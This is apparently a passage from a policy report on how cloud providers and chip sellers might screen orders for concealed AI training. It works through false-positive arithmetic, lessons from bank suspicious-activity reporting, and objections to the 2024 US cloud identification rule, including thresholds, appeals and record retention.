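The US agencies that misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes were assessing a single purchase, whereas a cloud provider that screens all its orders may have to make thousands of such judgements a year. If very few customers are concealing training, most of the customers it flags will be honest, even if its test is good.

### Why most flags could be wrong

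Suppose a provider receives 10,000 orders a year, and 10 of them conceal training. Its screening catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the honest orders. These numbers are invented, although 3% is close to the false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for a classifier that could read the GPUs directly.

concealing orders flagged = 10 × 80% = 8

honest orders flagged = 9,990 × 3% ≈ 300

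Only 8 of the 308 flags (2.6%) are correct. The flag is still informative, because its likelihood ratio of about 27 raises the chance that an order conceals training from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 38. But a provider that refused every flagged order would turn away about 37 honest customers for each dishonest one.

If the provider could cut its false-positive rate to 0.1% and still catch 8 concealing orders, it would flag only about 10 honest ones, and 44% of its flags would be correct. But a stricter test would probably miss more concealing orders.

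The result depends just as much on the base rate. The table keeps the 80% detection rate and varies the number of concealing orders.

| Concealing orders per 10,000 | Flags that are right, at 3% false positives | Flags that are right, at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 44% |
| 100 | 21% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. The base rate can also change with the law. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad openly, so it had less reason to hide what it was doing.

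### Combining two signs

A provider could wait for two signs before acting. Suppose each sign appears in 80% of concealing orders and 3% of honest ones, and that within each group, having one sign doesn't change an order's chance of having the other. Both signs will then appear in 64% of concealing orders and 0.09% of honest ones. On average, the provider would catch 6.4 of the 10 concealing orders and flag 9 honest customers, compared with 300 if it acted on one sign.

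If it acted on either sign, it would catch 9.6 of the 10 but flag about 590 honest customers.

Signs that tend to appear together are much less useful. Suppose half of the honest orders with the first sign also have the second, perhaps because both come from the same standard cluster design. Requiring both signs would then still flag 150 honest customers. Once the provider has seen the first sign, the second has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 (80% ÷ 50%).

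Some of the checks that BIS recommends overlap completely. A company founded after October 2022 can't have received advanced chips before then, so its lack of earlier purchases adds nothing to the founding date. New companies are also more likely to have little online presence. A seller who counts all three as separate red flags may have learned only that the customer is new.

A provider should look for signs with different causes. An unsuitable network and a hidden parent company, for example, are more likely to be independent, since an engineer usually chooses the network but has no say in who owns the company.

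### How large the population is

To apply the calculation to real orders, a seller would need to know how many orders there are, but the best public estimates are of data centres and chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, the size at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny. The range is a 70% confidence interval and is probably too low, because data on companies' private data centres and Chinese facilities was incomplete. At a 3% false-positive rate, screening 1,325 honest sites would produce about 40 false alarms, few enough for investigators to visit each site. Pilz and Heim also estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, for which the same rate would produce 300 to 900 false alarms.

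These figures do not count orders or customers, because one data centre may place many orders and serve hundreds of customers. They also leave out other buildings that use as much power, such as cryptocurrency mines. US government analysts have identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts per site, enough to run about 60,000 H100s.

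For chips, the same paper cites Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming the owners, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

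An unknown owner is not evidence of concealed use, because a million chips could belong to 100,000 businesses with ten each, most of which would have no reason to publish what they own. Identifying the owner also wouldn't prove that the declared use is true. Epoch has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, so an investigator who treated an unidentified location as suspicious would suspect most of the world's supply.

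Cloud accounts are harder to count because people disagree about which services a rule would cover. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, criticised the Commerce Department for estimating that its proposed cloud rule would affect 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year at each provider. The group argued that the definition was loose enough to include web hosting, and that nearly 200 million websites are live at any time. A 3% false-positive rate would produce 30 false alarms from 1,000 accounts and 6 million from 200 million. The government's definition of the service could affect the number of false alarms far more than the accuracy of the test.

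### What happened when banks screened customers

Egan and Heim based their cloud scheme on the rules for banks. US financial institutions must send a suspicious-activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect certain crimes. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023.

In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, 19 institutions reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate applied to all the reports, about one alert in 600 would have led to an inquiry.

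The banks had an interest in showing that the reports were a burden, and follow-up inquiries don't capture every use of a report, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. In a 2020 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that more than 72% of surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. That figure also includes other kinds of report, such as those on large cash transactions.

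The two findings are compatible, because investigators can find the database valuable even if they never use most of the reports in it. Neither finding gives a false-positive rate. A report that nobody followed up may still have described a real crime.

Estimates of the cost also measure different things. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022. They put FinCEN's 2024 budget at $229 million, less than 1% of that amount. The GAO looked only at 11 banks' direct costs of complying with the main US law on bank reporting in 2018. These came to about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

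Banks sometimes respond to cost and legal risk by dropping customers. The GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Some of those customers may have been laundering money, so the estimate doesn't show how many honest people lost accounts. The GAO also estimated that about 80% of the banks limited or refused accounts for types of customer that attracted closer regulatory attention, which affects honest businesses too.

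A cloud provider could have the same incentive with small customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey in which banks said each customer review cost between $500 and $4,500. Fenergo, which conducted the survey, sells software for these reviews. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, renting one GPU for a month costs about $1,800, so the review could cost more than the rental. For the furniture-shop company's $29 million order, even a $4,500 review would cost less than 0.02% of the price.

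### Honest customers who may look suspicious

Official guidance and proposals for cloud providers contain many signs that are common among particular groups of honest customers.

| Customer | Signs it may show | Ordinary explanation | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firm | No chips before October 2022, recent founding date, little online presence | It was founded to work on AI | Investors, premises, named staff |
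| University | One cluster with many purposes, staff with foreign posts | Researchers share machines and work with colleagues abroad | List of projects, rules on who has access |
| Reseller | No named end users | It has not found buyers yet, or wants to keep their names from its supplier | End users' names before delivery |
| Firm expecting to grow | More capacity than it needs now, a sharp rise in orders | Chips are scarce, or investors expect more users | Forecasts, funding, plans for the spare capacity |
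| Firm with foreign ties | Foreign directors, owners or internet traffic | It has founders, staff or customers abroad | Ownership records, named users |

New firms may find it especially hard to clear themselves of suspicion. An established company can show years of accounts and earlier projects, while a start-up may have only a plan and some investors' money. If the declared purpose is a new product, the provider can't compare the product's computing needs with those of existing users.

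A firm that orders ahead can also match two of Egan and Heim's signs, buying more than its current project needs and leaving many machines idle. Checking that it has money and a plausible growth forecast would help, but a forecast is easy to make up. The provider could instead offer to supply some GPUs now and reserve the rest. An honest firm worried about shortages might accept, although it might still want everything at once to get a discount.

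Resellers have a commercial reason to keep their customers' names private. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition points out that a supplier with those names could try to sell to the customers directly. A reseller's refusal to name end users is therefore weaker evidence of diversion, even though BIS now expects sellers to find out who the end users are. An independent checker could confirm the names without giving them to the supplier.

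A single ordinary foreign tie can raise several red flags. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could consider reporting a customer to the government if it has strong links to a "country of concern". The factors they list include senior managers affiliated with research institutions in that country, connections from internet addresses there, and large data transfers to or from it. A university laboratory with a partner in Shanghai could match all three because of one joint project. These factors matter when the law restricts companies from that country, but they are weak evidence of whether the laboratory is telling the truth about how it uses the GPUs.

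A report to the government can also harm an honest customer more than a question from the provider would, because the customer may never find out about the report and so have no chance to answer it.

### Objections to the 2024 cloud rule

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report some of those customers' AI training. The burden on honest customers was a major theme in the response. The department received 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

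The department estimated that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition responded by citing the survey of banks, in which a single review took between 31 and 210 days. The survey is a poor guide to checks on cloud customers, because banks have to investigate much more than a customer's identity. But the department's estimate may have been far too low for companies with complicated ownership.

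One coalition member calculated that a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks. The identification rules were aimed at foreign customers, but a provider would also have to check Americans to know who was foreign. BSA (2024), a trade group for large software companies, made the same point and warned that foreign competitors would not bear the cost.

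Egan and Heim answer the general objection about cost by setting a high threshold. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and argue that customers and providers at that scale can afford the checks. Heim and colleagues likewise want oversight to focus on the few customers who build the most advanced systems. A high threshold would spare someone who hosts a blog, but the identity checks in the 2024 proposal had no such threshold.

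Critics also worried about privacy. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, warned that providers would probably keep copies of passports and other documents to prove they had made the checks. It was particularly concerned about journalists, dissidents and people who often travel abroad on business. A threshold based on computing power would protect most of these people, since a journalist is unlikely to rent thousands of GPUs, but it would do less to protect an AI company's trade secrets.

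The group's legal objection applies to orders of any size. The group argued that the Stored Communications Act bars many cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, so the department could not demand routine reports on foreign customers who train large models. BSA raised the same concern.

The reporting duty covered large models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The Center for Democracy & Technology thought this could include almost any large model that generates text or images, because the proposed definition mentioned misinformation. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but agreed that the definition was too broad, since it would probably cover any model that can write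 computer code. Under that definition, the government would receive reports about almost every foreign developer of large models, most of them with no connection to cyberattacks.

Several groups doubted that identity checks would work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* predicts that bad actors would use American front customers or fake American identities, which could give providers a false sense of security. The institute thinks the checks would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred that providers follow good cybersecurity practices.

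The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also quotes a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded that the checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. But the committee acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs, so its conclusion rested on judgement. The committee was also considering cyberattacks, for which a criminal may need only a cheap server for a few days. It is harder to keep up a false identity for months while renting thousands of GPUs, although the Singapore and Company-1 cases suggest that front companies can do it.

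Feldgoise and Dohmen accept that identity checks won't stop every malicious customer, but consider the checks an important first step that could deter some and help identify others. They would delay reports on AI training until US allies adopted similar rules, because otherwise both honest and dishonest developers might move to foreign providers.

### Checking only large orders

A size threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 orders in the earlier example are too small to train a large model, and all 10 concealing orders are among the other 1,000. If the provider screens only those 1,000, it still catches 8 but wrongly flags about 30 customers instead of 300. The share of flags that are correct rises from 2.6% to 21%, even though the test is no more accurate.

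A provider that checks only orders above a compute threshold can't catch concealed training below it, including large projects that a customer has split between providers. BSA recommended a threshold of 10^26 operations for reports on AI training, but acknowledged that this would include some large jobs that weren't training and miss powerful smaller models. Feldgoise and Dohmen also favour a threshold, but warn that a low one would flag more models than anyone could review.

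Thresholds can also cause false alarms if orders just below them start to look suspicious. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Egan and Heim write that some customers began splitting their deposits to avoid this. Splitting deposits for that purpose is now a crime, even if the money is legal. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed 278 Internal Revenue Service investigations of this practice and found that the money came from a legal source in 91% of them. Some of the people investigated may have broken the law on splitting deposits, but most were not hiding the proceeds of another crime.

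A cloud customer might order slightly less than the threshold to avoid paperwork that would delay its project. A provider that flags orders just below the threshold would catch some concealed training but lose part of the benefit of having a threshold.

### Asking before refusing

BIS already asks sellers to resolve red flags, which means inquiring before they refuse. In the original example, the provider would have to question 308 customers. At the banks' reported $500 to $4,500 per review, this would cost $154,000 to $1.4 million, or about $19,000 to $173,000 for each concealing order flagged. If all 300 honest orders were as large as the furniture-shop company's, refusing them would cost the provider $8.7 billion in sales.

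A provider can reduce the burden of false alarms with graded checks. It asks every flagged customer a few simple questions and investigates further only if the answers don't explain the order. Suppose it flags 300 honest customers and 8 of the 10 who are concealing training, and the questions clear 270 of the honest customers and 2 of the dishonest ones. The provider then has 36 cases left to investigate, 6 of which conceal training. Most of the honest customers avoid a long review, but the provider now misses 4 of the 10 dishonest customers instead of 2, because 2 of them gave convincing answers.

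The best early questions are ones an honest customer can answer from existing records. A customer shouldn't have to reveal trade secrets to answer a question about network speed. In the later stages of a review, the provider could ask for documents, consult a specialist in the declared use, or make monitoring a condition of the rental.

Delays can harm customers even if the provider eventually accepts the order. The slowest bank review in the survey took 210 days, which is longer than the furniture-shop company's four-month rental. BSA wants providers to be able to give customers access during identity checks. That would prevent most of the delay, but a customer could use the access to train a model before the checks are finished. At 40% of top speed, 4,000 H100s can do about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or 4.3 × 10^24 during a 31-day review. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 after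 about 72 days.

The provider could instead start the customer with 400 GPUs. This would let an honest company begin setting up its software, while limiting any customer to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP during a 31-day review. A company that needs all its GPUs at once would still lose time.

### Outside review and appeals

Providers may apply even good procedures badly. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) recommended that each provider send the government a small random sample of real cases every year to show how it had checked its customers. The group wanted stronger enforcement, but the sample could also help honest customers if it included orders the provider had refused or delayed. A reviewer could then see, for example, whether the provider was treating every foreign customer as suspicious.

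A random sample reduces detection only slightly, because the provider still checks every customer. If only 10 in 10,000 orders conceal training, a small sample will probably include none of them, so it is better for finding careless procedures and unnecessary refusals than for measuring how many cases the provider misses. Sampling also exposes some honest customers' records to the government, unless the provider removes their names or an independent auditor reads the files instead.

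Customers are better protected if the government needs a subpoena to see their records. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that the government can already subpoena such records in a criminal investigation. But investigators would need a reason to ask about a particular customer, so they could not routinely add up everyone's orders to find projects split between providers.

An appeal would help customers whose orders are refused. BSA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition both ask for appeals for providers when the government denies or withdraws their exemption from the checks. Customers would need a separate right to challenge a refusal, preferably before someone who understands the declared use and did not make the original decision. The reviewer would have to decide quickly, because the provider may rent the same GPUs to someone else.

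For an appeal to be useful, the provider has to tell the customer what looked wrong, but this makes some concealment harder to detect because a dishonest customer learns which mismatch the provider noticed. The provider could give the customer a general reason, such as "the network does not fit the stated use", and share the details of its method only with the reviewer. Some customers who are concealing training would still win their appeals, just as some would answer the original questions convincingly.

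### Keeping and deleting records

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep identity records for two years after a foreign customer closed or last used its account. BSA wanted to reduce this to 90 days, arguing that stored customer data attracts hackers. The Center for Democracy & Technology also wanted a shorter period, less data, and prompt deletion of the documents customers had used to prove they were American.

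Early deletion makes it harder to investigate a customer who has already left. The officials investigating Megaspeed, for example, asked for Nvidia's sales records months after they first became suspicious. If a cloud customer finished training in four months and a whistleblower came forward a year later, a provider that deleted its records after 90 days would have nothing to compare with the whistleblower's account.

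Providers could reduce this loss by setting different retention rules for different records. They rarely need to keep a copy of a passport once they have verified it. A record of the company's name, declared purpose, hardware and rental dates is much more useful for finding a specification mismatch, and most of it is already in the contract or invoices. Keeping this smaller record for a long time would still carry some risk, because competitors could learn about a company's plans if the data leaked.

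### Protecting sellers who report or believe a customer

US law protects banks from customer lawsuits over suspicious-activity reports. A similar rule for chip sellers and cloud providers would make them more willing to report an unexplained order. Congress might have to pass it, since the Stored Communications Act could otherwise prohibit some cloud providers from sharing the records.

This protection doesn't directly reduce detection, but it can encourage unnecessary reports. Egan and Heim describe how banks largely ignored their reporting duties until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which reports rose sharply. A seller that faces a penalty for missing concealed training but loses nothing by reporting an honest customer has a strong reason to report every doubtful order. Government staff would then have less time for each case and might miss the important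 ones.

The law could protect only reports that identify a specific mismatch and include the customer's explanation. This would discourage sellers from reporting whole categories of customer, such as every start-up with a Chinese founder. Some correct suspicions would also go unreported because the salesperson could not put them into words.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed a different protection, for providers that rely on what customers tell them. Providers outside the mass market could treat a customer as American if it had a US billing address, signed up from a US internet address or certified that it was American. For foreign companies, providers would only have to make two good-faith requests for ownership details at sign-up and repeat them each year, even if the customer never answered. These rules would spare many honest customers a long review, but Alan Hao Hsu's Houston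 company could have passed the address test, and a front company could ignore the requests.

The coalition also wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own statement about whether it was training a large model covered by the rule. That provision alone would let customers avoid detection by lying. The coalition's proposal on foreign individuals' identities made an exception where the provider has specific reasons to believe a statement is false. The same exception could apply to statements about training. A mismatch between an order and its declared purpose might count as such a reason, so a provider that noticed one would have to ask about it to keep its protection.
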